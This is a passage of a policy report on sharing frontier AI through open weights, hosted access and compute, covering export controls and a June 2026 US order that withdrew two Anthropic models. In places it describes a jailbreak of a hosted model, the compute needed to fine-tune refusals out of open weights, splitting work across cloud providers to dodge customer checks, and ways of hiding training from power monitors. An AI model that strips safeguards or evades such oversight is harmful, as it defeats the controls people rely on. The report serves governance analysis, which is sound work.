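Some opponents of restriction accept that open weights are risky but argue that withholding them would be worse. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, makes this argument about countries that cannot train their own models. If these countries lose legal access to open weights and get nothing in return, Gomes expects them to use AI through informal channels, depend more on foreign cloud companies and turn to providers outside Western rules. Regulators would then see less of how people use AI, and the risk might hardly fall.

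American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Gomes also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned.

Both findings show that people evade restrictions, but neither shows that restricting weights reduces oversight. Smugglers deal in physical goods, and seizing a shipment is a partial success for the controls. The banned tools in the survey were public AI services, which are mostly hosted, so the providers could still see the staff who used them. A foreign cloud company can also see the users who depend on it, even if that dependence is unwelcome for other reasons. Someone who runs downloaded weights on a private machine is less visible than any of these users.

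The argument is stronger about which models people choose. When American safeguards hindered Hugging Face's staff during an incident, they switched to a Chinese open-weight model before it was over. Raschka's figures also support the argument, since the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months ahead of the best American one in December. If only American developers stopped releasing weights, attackers would still have the most capable open-weight models, and American companies would lose users and influence. Restriction works much better if the leading developers in both countries take part.

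Gomes also points out that customers can fine-tune away the refusals of hosted models, so restricting weights doesn't solve that problem. But a host keeps its other safeguards when a customer fine-tunes a model, while a developer has none left once someone downloads the weights.

Gomes objects to restriction "without governed alternatives" and expects monitored cloud services with subsidised access to keep more users where someone can audit them. This argument supports hosted access and licensed hosts at least as well as release. Gomes prefers open weights that run on chips with built-in checks, though older chips without such checks will remain in use for years.

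Clark sees a problem for policy because most plans for AI safety assume that a few companies run the powerful models and that governments can intervene with those companies. A strong open-weight model removes that point of control for everybody, including governments that had no part in the decision to release it.

### Stricter thresholds for open weights

Developers who want to keep releasing weights need a rule for when to stop. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues at Z.AI and the social enterprise Concordia AI proposed such a rule. It builds on an earlier framework that sets two kinds of limit in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Red lines are outcomes that nobody should accept, and yellow lines are early warnings that call for stronger precautions.

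The main change for open weights is a wider margin of safety. A hosted model can come fairly close to a limit because filters, monitoring and account bans reduce the risk. A released model has none of these, so Tse and colleagues treat it as having crossed the same limit at a lower level of ability.

Open weights also change what developers should measure. A developer can assess a hosted model as customers will use it, but for an open release it should assess the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of the weights through fine-tuning. It should then consider who could obtain the model and where they might run it, and compare the resulting danger with society's ability to withstand the harm. Better defences against hacking, for example, would allow the release of a more capable model.

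The result places a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer may publish the weights in full, provided the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the model's safeguards. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage the release, perhaps by offering hosted access first or letting only vetted researchers download the model. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. Developers should also check periodically whether releases that were each acceptable have together raised the total risk too far.

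The framework would be hard to enforce, because it gives no figure for how much lower the limits should be and relies on an overall judgement. Two developers could apply it honestly to the same model and reach opposite decisions. Taking account of society's resilience is also difficult, because a published model reaches every country on the same day, including those with the weakest hospitals and the oldest software. A developer that judges by its own country's defences will set the limit too high for others.

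The amount of testing depends on how capable a model is compared with the best closed models. Models that surpass them get the most intensive checks, including an outside audit, while those well below them need only light checks. This saves effort on harmless models, but the best closed models improve quickly. A model that would have needed an audit in June could qualify for lighter checks by the following spring, even if few organisations had improved their defences.

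Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. Citing the model's dual-use risks, Z.AI let vetted security partners test it first, then opened hosted access more widely, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The delay gave defenders some time, but the framework's own rule for the green zone justifies full release only if GLM-5.3 is broadly acceptable without any safeguards. Irregular and Anthropic both tested the model, and Anthropic's researchers concluded that the release had significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious actors.

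## Sharing computing power

Kimi K3's weights are free to download, but running the model takes a machine whose AI chips have enough combined memory to hold nearly all of the weights, which total about 1.56 terabytes. Many countries have hardly any such chips. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, with AI chips available in 30 of them, and an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters.

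Compute is riskier to share now that recipients can use it dangerously without first training their own model. Chips still contain no knowledge of viruses or hacking, but that is now a weaker reason to consider them safe to share.

### Chips, rented machines, platforms and supercomputers

A supplier can sell or donate the chips themselves, where export law allows. The recipient has to provide a building, electricity, cooling and engineers, but it doesn't have to tell anyone what it runs.

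The supplier can also keep the chips and let others use them. A cloud company can rent out raw machines, on which customers install whatever software they like, or a managed platform with ready-made tools. Dennis and colleagues expect raw machines to suit technically advanced users who want to design new kinds of model, and platforms to suit people who would rather build applications than manage hardware. Governments can grant researchers time on a public supercomputer. Several governments could share the cost of one, as European states did for particle physics at CERN.

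| | Chips handed over | Rented raw machines | Managed platform | Time on a public supercomputer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can the recipient make the system do? | Anything its models and skills allow | The same, for as long as it rents | Whatever the platform's tools and models allow | The approved project, or something else if nobody checks |
| Can it remove the safeguards? | Yes, from any open-weight model | Yes, from any open-weight model | Only if the platform accepts outside weights or fine-tuning | Yes, if it may bring its own weights |
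| Does the provider see the use? | No | It sees who pays and how hard the chips work, but not normally the content | More, because its own software does the work | It sees the application and how much computing each job uses |
| Can the provider withdraw it? | No, apart from spare parts and future deliveries | Yes, at once | Yes, at once | Yes, at once |
| Can the recipient pass it on? | Yes, by reselling the chips or their use | It can resell time and copy out any model it trains | It can share its login and perhaps export a model | It can take away any model it trains |

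A managed platform is very close to hosted access if customers can use only the provider's models. If they can upload their own weights, it is closer to a rented machine, and the provider's filters may no longer apply. A government that funds "platform access" should find out whether the platform allows such uploads.

Cloud providers can stop a job within moments, which makes rented compute much easier to withdraw than donated chips. Dennis and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage because a donor can increase or reduce the supply as a project's needs change. But a customer that has already trained a model and copied it elsewhere keeps the model after the account closes.

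### Training a frontier model

What a recipient can do with 1,000 chips depends on the models, data, methods and skilled staff it already has. A recipient with none of these could still use the chips for weather forecasting, but not for AI.

Training a new model from scratch takes the most compute. Developers measure the work in operations, which are single multiplications or additions. The time required is

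total operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second).

A modern chip might perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. That is about 40% of the top speed of an Nvidia H100, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which EU law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", would take a recipient about eight years with 1,000 chips, or about nine and a half months with 10,000.

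The leaders would keep increasing their computing power in the meantime. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips, Ansari (2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, it would double 16 times in eight years, a 65,000-fold increase. The pace may well slow, but a recipient with 1,000 chips would still finish far behind.

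It could train a respectable smaller model, though. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model from South Korea's national effort to build its own AI. The model has 688 billion parameters but uses 33 billion for each token, and its developers trained it on about 8.5 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, or about 1.7 × 10^24 operations in total. A thousand chips could do that in seven weeks. The estimate leaves out experiments, failed runs and the extra computation for some kinds of post-training, and the team had built an earlier model. A country with the same chips but no experienced team would take much longer, or might not succeed.

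Woodward and Rogoyski similarly think that small and middle powers can control how they run and deploy AI, but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace, because the cost of leading-edge AI grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year.

### Running a model that someone else trained

Running an existing model takes far fewer chips than training one. Moonshot AI's announcement of its model, *Kimi K3*, recommends running it on 64 or more chips with fast connections between them. The model also runs on fewer chips. The recommendation is about efficiency, because a larger group of closely connected chips can serve many users at a lower cost per answer.

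The developers of vLLM, a free program for running AI models, got Kimi K3 working on eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X chips. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that the model barely fits on eight B300s and needs at least 16 of Nvidia's previous version, the B200, which has less memory. Nvidia's older H200 chips also work when spread over two servers, according to vLLM's instructions for running the model, *Kimi K3* (2026).

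Speed is not a major obstacle either. On 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, Kimi K3 produced 118 tokens per second for a single user, which is faster than anyone can read. Adding a small helper model that guesses several tokens ahead raised the speed to 370 tokens per second. AMD (2026) also ran the model on a single eight-chip server and checked that it answered more than 1,300 school mathematics problems properly, but made no claims about speed.

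A grant of 1,000 chips would take eight years to complete a frontier training run, but it could run Kimi K3 as soon as someone installed the model. The chips would be enough for 15 copies at the size Moonshot recommends, or 125 copies at eight chips each. AMD set up its server to accept up to 64 requests at once, so 125 such servers could in principle handle 8,000, though perhaps slowly. The print-server campaign that Ezra and Zhang described needed only a few hundred AI agents.

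Retraining the model to remove its refusals or add knowledge is also feasible. O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million tokens when they tried to restore knowledge about biological weapons to their filtered models. Kimi K3 uses about 103 billion parameters for each token, so training it on that many more tokens would take about 1.9 × 10^20 operations by the same rule of thumb, which 64 chips could do in two hours. In practice, retraining would take longer. Changing every weight also needs much more memory than running the model, but engineers often avoid this need by changing only a small part of the model.

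Larger improvements still need a lot of compute. A recipient with 64 chips could not repeat the post-training that produced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI says covered hundreds of fields, but it could wait for Moonshot to publish the weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the model's download page, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the same as Kimi K3, so the improved model should run on similar hardware.

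Released weights have therefore changed what a recipient can do with a modest grant of compute. A donor that approved 64 chips in July might have judged the risk by what Kimi K3 could do. By November, the same chips could probably run a model that AISI found comparable to Mythos 5 on its new simulated networks. To assess a grant of chips, a donor has to estimate which open models will be released during the several years the chips will be in use.

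Sharing computing power adds less risk than this suggests if the recipient could get the model another way. Moonshot sells hosted access to Kimi K3 for $15 per million output tokens, and cloud companies rent out chips by the hour. A private supply of compute lets someone planning an attack keep their requests hidden and retrain the model without anyone being able to stop them. These advantages matter most to governments and organised groups that need to hide their plans, and less to an amateur who could use a hosted service without attracting attention.

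### Customer checks

Cloud providers are well placed to notice some kinds of misuse. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) compares them to banks, which verify customers' identities, keep records and refuse some transactions. To bill customers, providers already record how many chips each one uses and for how long. They also know how the chips are connected, how much power they draw and how much data passes between them.

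These records can show whether a customer is training AI without anyone reading the customer's data, because training keeps many chips busy for weeks and makes them exchange results constantly. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power and network use. Nobody had systematically tested them on customers who were trying to disguise their work, so the 95% figure applies only to customers who aren't doing so.

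In a customer check, the provider establishes and records who owns the company, who runs it and what it says it wants the chips for. The provider could also count each customer's chip-hours and flag any customer approaching a legal threshold, without access to the customer's code. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) considers extending such checks to technology companies that use their own chips, since a scheme limited to cloud customers would miss them.

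Customers can avoid the checks by dividing their work among several providers. This is awkward for a large training run because the chips have to exchange so much data, although start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Dividing the work is easy for a customer who only wants to run Kimi K3. A customer who rents eight suitable chips from each of ten providers can run ten separate copies, and each provider would see only a single server in use.

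Checking who customers are is therefore more useful here than checking how much computing power they rent. A provider that knows its customers can refuse a sanctioned group or help the police after an attack, even if the attacker rented only eight chips. But most small customers are harmless, and checking all of them thoroughly would be expensive for providers and would drive some customers to less careful competitors.

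A US executive order of October 2023 required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when those customers used the service to train large models. The government revoked the order in January 2025. In April 2026, Ansari rated customer checks as feasible in the near term and identified coordination between providers as the main difficulty.

### Reports of large training runs

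The same American order required reports on computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. That would take about 100,000 H100s running at top speed, so a donated cluster of 1,000 chips would have fallen far below the reporting threshold.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is still law. A developer whose model exceeds it must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A thousand of the chips in the earlier example would take about nine and a half months to perform that many operations, and A.X K2 used about a sixth as many.

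Governments can learn from reporting who is training the largest models, but the developers supply the figures. Ansari found that none of the EU, the United States and Britain had an independent technical way to check them. Developers can also stay below a threshold by distilling a larger model, by enlarging a small one after its initial training, or by using more compute when the model answers questions.

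Fine-tuning is the largest gap in controls on shared compute. The two-hour job on Kimi K3 would use about one fifty-thousandth of the EU threshold. Gomes notes that European rules for people who modify a model apply only to significant changes, while removing a model's refusals takes very little compute. A lower threshold would not help much, because it would also cover thousands of companies that adapt models for ordinary work.

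### Monitoring built into hardware

No cloud provider monitors how donated chips are used, so some researchers want to monitor the hardware itself. The table lists the main proposals with Ansari's assessments from April 2026, except where newer work has superseded them.

| Method | What it could detect | Main limit | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits by inspectors | Undeclared chips or altered equipment | Takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous | Possible now |
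| Power meters | Large clusters, and perhaps hidden training | Cannot show what a running model is used for | Coarse metering in use; detection of training tested in simulation |
| Location checks | Chips that have left the agreed country | Cannot show what the chips are doing | Near-term |
| Tamper-resistant operation counters | How much computing a chip has done | Chips already sold do not have them | Needs years of development |
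| Licences that expire | Little by themselves, but they can slow or stop a chip | Recipients may refuse chips that a foreign state can disable | Needs years of development |

Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Several servers in different places can narrow down its location. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Such checks would help a donor discover that somebody had resold its chips abroad.

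Power meters can reveal more, because thousands of chips work in step and then exchange results during training, which gives a data centre's power use a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for this rhythm in simulated data centres whose operators said they were only running finished models. The method caught at least 96% of training runs when operators made no attempt to hide them, with false alarms 1% of the time. Of eight ways to hide training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step evaded the method, which still caught at least 87% of these runs over a full day. Small-scale tests suggested that hiding would also require two to four times as much compute to train an equally good model.

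These are strong results for a simple meter, although a real data centre may be messier than a simulated one. A donor could use the meter to check whether a recipient is secretly training a large model. It would not help a donor who worries about how the recipient uses Kimi K3, because the operator has already declared that it is running that model. The meter would not distinguish between using the model to translate hospital leaflets and using it to attack the hospital.

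Readings from the chips themselves share this weakness, and a dishonest operator could also fake them by inventing values or replaying a recording of permitted work. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) notes that the readings reliably reveal training by an honest operator, but that the operator's own software collects them. A separate sensor that the operator does not control avoids this problem, which is one reason to prefer a sealed power meter.

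Chip licences that expire would give a donor some of the control that a cloud company has. Under one proposal, a chip that did not receive a new licence in time would slow to 1% of its normal speed. Intel has already sold a similar system for unlocking features on its processors, so the basic idea is commercially realistic. It is much harder to protect such a system from a government that can open up the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that these mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

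Recipients also have good reason to object to a remote off-switch, since many countries want their own chips so that no foreign supplier can cut them off. Some researchers propose requiring several governments to agree before anyone can disable a chip, but nobody has worked out the details. Until then, a donor that wants the option to withdraw compute would do better to rent it out than to give chips away.

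### How public schemes choose their users

Governments already share computing power at home. Davies and Vipra (2025) studied such schemes in *Computing Commons* for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. The American NAIRR and the British AIRR focus on AI and mainly serve researchers in their own countries. EuroHPC runs general-purpose supercomputers that European researchers can use across national borders. India instead gives vouchers for commercial cloud services.

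Most of the schemes mainly serve research communities, so they first screen users by limiting who may apply. This excludes anonymous users and gives the operator an institution to contact if something goes wrong. Supercomputer centres also commonly ask applicants to describe their project, which is more than a commercial cloud company usually knows about a customer.

Misuse has received less attention than fairness and value for money. In their summary, Davies and Vipra list drawbacks such as subsidising dominant companies and spreading investment too thinly, but not dangerous use by a recipient. They recommend exploring conditions on access, mainly to stop private companies from capturing the benefits of public spending. Dennis and colleagues suggest choosing the users of an international pool by criteria such as location and whether their work would benefit poorer countries. They discuss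 security risks separately, as a problem for compute sharing in general.

A project could meet all of these criteria and still be dangerous. Suppose a university applies for 64 chips to fine-tune an open model on virology papers so that the model can help design vaccines. The work has scientific merit and could benefit poorer countries, but it might also restore knowledge that the developer had filtered out to keep the model from helping with biological weapons. A reviewer who judged only the science would probably approve the application.

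Terms differ between schemes, so a government should read them before assuming that scientific review includes a check for misuse. The operator could ask on the application form which model the team will use, what data it will train the model on and whether it plans to publish the altered weights. The operator could then compare the answers with the jobs the team runs. It might approve the vaccine project on condition that the altered weights never leave the supercomputer.

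## Export law and the withdrawal of access in June 2026

A company may need its government's permission to share chips or a model abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which exports need a licence, and its rules cover information as well as goods. If an engineer in California gives controlled technology to a foreign colleague there, BIS counts this as a "deemed export" to the colleague's home country, even though nothing has crossed a border.

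Until 2026, US export rules restricted chips heavily but let most people abroad use American models over a network. In June the government demanded a licence for foreign use of two Anthropic models, and users everywhere lost access to them for almost three weeks.

### Chips and weights

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, mainly to limit what Chinese companies can train and run. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement worldwide. Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025) explains that 18 allied countries were largely exempt, while most others each got a quota equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to last until the end of 2027. Countries that gave Washington security assurances could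 get up to twice as many.

The rule also put model weights on the control list for the first time. It covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and BIS would normally refuse a licence to export them unless the recipient was headquartered in an allied country. In most other countries, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, only American or allied companies could store such weights, in data centres that met strict security standards. An American cloud company could therefore have hosted a closed model in Nairobi, but the Kenyan government would have struggled to get its own copy.

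Open weights were exempt. BIS's rules generally leave out information that anyone can already get, partly to protect free speech. A developer therefore needed a licence to give one foreign ministry a copy of a model but could publish the same weights without one, which would make them available to the ministry and to everyone the rule was meant to exclude.

The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before most of it would have taken effect. Industry and allied governments had protested, and officials said it stifled American innovation. BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the entry for model weights, only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A developer that wants to place weights with a host abroad therefore no longer has a published threshold to check.

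### Use over a network

In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS concluded that a foreign customer who uses a program over a network, without receiving its source code or underlying technology, has not received an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that these opinions are still on the BIS website and that companies have relied on them widely.

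Many in Congress seem to have read the law the same way. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote use of restricted technology. The bill would have had little purpose if BIS already had that power.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 for the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 for approved organisations. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and their report reached the government.

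At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. From then on it needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. This included its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

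Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's version from David Sacks, who said that a trusted partner had shown the jailbreak could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow trick that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that the government had made its own assessment, and he named CAISI as the office responsible for such work. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers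 tested both the original and the improved safeguards on Fable 5 and found both extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is hard to see why the government needed a worldwide ban.

Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies and government agencies. Fable 5 remained under export control, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, for users the government knew. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

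The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give government testers early access to future models and their safeguards, and to report serious jailbreaks quickly. Anthropic and the government were still discussing when to restore access to Mythos 5 for Project Glasswing's other members, including those abroad.

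### Why lawyers called the order novel

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which is used to notify one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. BIS had sent them to Nvidia about chips for China, but the government had never used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

He cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when an export might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown notes that this regulation names particular countries, whereas the order covered every foreigner. The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the government's concern a factual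 basis, but says the order's worldwide reach has no precedent.

It was also unclear what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. BIS's rules define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use another controlled item, and the letter did not identify one. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers could qualify, such as instructions for using controlled hacking tools. That theory could also apply to a report that someone at Anthropic wrote with the model and emailed abroad, so sharing only results would not always avoid the law. But the theory covers only dangerous answers, so to justify banning every foreign user on that basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers.

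The hardest legal question is whether letting someone use a model "releases" its technology to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not, because users see the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

The government could reply that distillation lets users copy a model's abilities from its answers. The Harvard essay compares this with ordinary software. A skilled person can reconstruct something like a finished program's source code, yet under BIS's rules, giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export.

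The comparison works well for ordinary customers. A Canadian programmer who asks a few hundred questions gets nothing close to a copy of Fable 5. It is less convincing for the developers Anthropic accused of collecting 16 million exchanges, since they wanted the answers to build a rival model. But a limit on bulk collection would address that problem without cutting off the programmer.

Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* describes a deeper mismatch between export law and hosted models. Export law deals with separate transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another, while a hosted model is a service that people around the world use continuously. A licensing officer can examine the buyer of one shipment of chips, but nobody can review each of the millions of conversations people have with a model in a day.

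Even so, Rozenshtein considered the legal basis at least plausible, while saying that the facts were murky and that Congress should set proper standards.

### The lawsuit and the rules since June

Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers went to court. Legion LegalTech is an American company whose developers in Canada had lost access to the model they worked with. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the case, which Legion filed in Washington on 23 June. Legion asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that it "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest", as quoted by War on the Rocks. The government lifted the controls a week later. That ended most of what Legion had sued to stop, so a court may never decide whether using a hosted model is an export.

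Members of the House had already written to the Commerce Department on 18 June about what their letter calls a significant new application of its powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). At a July hearing covered by S&P Global (2026), Kessler said that, unlike licence decisions, "is informed" letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy in private letters to single companies.

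The government's review of new models is officially voluntary. An executive order of 2 June invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release and states that this is not a licensing requirement. Kessler told the hearing that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. A foreign government that depends on an American model therefore can't read the rules that may decide whether it gets access to the next one.

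BIS has since issued a public rule on chips that sets a numerical threshold. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and is meant to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in other countries to access chips they may not import. It requires a supplier to have a licence to export advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries. Because the licence covers the export of the chips, BIS did not have to claim that remote use is itself an export.

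The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. But the same number of H200s, which have more memory, could run about 47 copies of Kimi K3. The rule therefore limits training frontier models much more than using existing ones.

It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass them on. American-owned buyers are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. A donor now has to apply for a licence to give chips to a Brazilian university.

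### China's draft controls

China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a list of 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The ministry said that most AI technology could still be exported freely and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

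Under the draft, a Chinese developer would need a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or an API. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports.

| Way of sharing | United States, December 2026 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Licence for many chip exports, including chips for data centres that do large amounts of work for Chinese companies | Some technology for computing clusters needs a licence |
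| Weights placed with a host abroad | No entry on the control list, but BIS can require a licence by letter | Licence for restricted models |
| Hosted access | Traditionally no licence, but BIS required one for two models in June | No licence |
| Released weights | No licence for published weights | No licence if already public; simplified licensing for open-source exports |

China's draft takes better account than Lutnick's order did of how much control a developer keeps under each mode of sharing. A Chinese developer that hosts a model can still monitor its foreign users and cut them off, so the government gives up little by allowing it. The developer has much less control once the weights are on a server abroad. The exemption for published technology is realistic, since a licence requirement could not bring back the copies of Kimi K3 already downloaded.

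Future open releases are less certain. Even under simplified licensing, Beijing could presumably delay or refuse the release of a new model on its list. The final list may differ from the draft. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

### A safeguard and a dependency

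In June, Anthropic cut off two models worldwide within hours, which showed how fast a supplier can withdraw hosted access. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks said, the shutdown would have stopped anyone from using it again.

The withdrawal was also a crude use of that power, because the government made Anthropic take the models away from defenders as well as attackers. Axios reported that the loss had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. A host can act more narrowly by blocking one kind of request or suspending one account, and a new filter eventually resolved the dispute.

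Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to frontier AI is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days, even from its allies. Users in allied countries had no warning and no remedy under their contracts. HSF Kramer advises companies that rely on American models to review their contracts and plan for a sudden loss of access.

European allies were already frustrated at having to wait for the strongest models. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes EU institutions openly demanding access to Mythos while allies built their own defence AI. The official agenda for the July summit barely mentioned the issue. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, said that AI was changing the threats NATO faces and that the alliance had to adapt.

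Christakis replies in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. He argues that it may have reflected a real security concern or a misguided response to one. The terms of the order support him, since they treated a French bank no worse than a foreign engineer at Anthropic. But Lutnick's first exemptions went to American institutions, and Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Lutnick described the talks as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The intent behind the order also doesn't change the harm to a hospital abroad that loses a tool during an attack.

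A future order could also be easier to impose on foreigners alone. In June, Americans lost access too, which gave the government a strong reason to settle quickly. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If it can reliably identify foreign users, it could comply next time without disconnecting Americans, which would reduce pressure at home to restore the service.

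Countries that fear losing access have a reason to want model weights, because no supplier can withdraw weights that a country holds on its own machines. Lawfare calls Z.AI's release of GLM-5.2 on 13 June the market's reply to the shutdown, and notes that Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own open model the next day. The timing is weak evidence of a reply, because neither developer could have built a model so quickly. But Z.AI did have good reason to advertise a model that users anywhere could download and run on their own hardware.

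Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries spread the risk by negotiating guarantees of access, running models on domestic machines, keeping open-weight models in reserve and pooling resources with neighbours. They also stress basic security, because most successful intrusions still exploit ordinary failings such as unpatched systems. A country that fixed those failings would lose less if a foreign supplier cut it off.

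Guarantees would help most if they limited the reasons for withdrawal. A supplier could keep the right to suspend a ministry's account if someone misused it, but promise notice and continued access to an older model if the problem was elsewhere. Anthropic's older models stayed online in June, so this fallback is technically easy. But the promise would also have to bind the American government, because Anthropic had not wanted to withdraw any models.

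A ministry that turns to open weights instead still needs chips to run them, and an American supplier may need an export licence to sell the ministry more chips.

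## A worked comparison of the five modes

Export law determines which modes of sharing a supplier may use, but the supplier still has to choose among the permitted modes. The table gives the answers to the five questions for each mode.

| Mode | What can the recipient make the system do? | Can it remove the safeguards? | Does the provider see the use? | Can the provider withdraw it? | Can the recipient pass it on? |
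|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results only | Nothing | No | Until delivery | Not after delivery | Yes |
| Hosted access | Whatever the filters let through | No, but it may get round them | Yes | Yes, within hours | Only logins and answers |
| Licensed host | Whatever the licence and software allow | Only by defeating the protection or through permitted fine-tuning | Only if the host shares its logs | Only if the model needs regular approval to run | Only the service, unless the weights leak |
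| Released weights | Anything the model can do or learn | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Compute | Anything its own models can do | Yes, from open-weight models | How much, if rented, but not what for | Yes if rented, no if donated | Chip time and any model it trains |

No mode looks safest in every column, so a supplier cannot rank the modes from the table alone. The supplier also has to estimate how many people each mode reaches, how often misuse would succeed and how much those people would gain.

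### An invented case

The following case and all its numbers are invented. A consortium of governments and companies has trained a model that finds software flaws better than anything the public can get. It wants to know how many harmful uses each mode of sharing would add over the coming year, and calculates

expected harmful uses = N × m × s × u

- N is the number of people able to use what the consortium shares.
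- m is the share of them who try to misuse it. The consortium assumes 0.001, or one person in a thousand, for every mode.
- s is the share of those attempts that succeed.
- u is the capability gained beyond what is freely available, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything the model can do).

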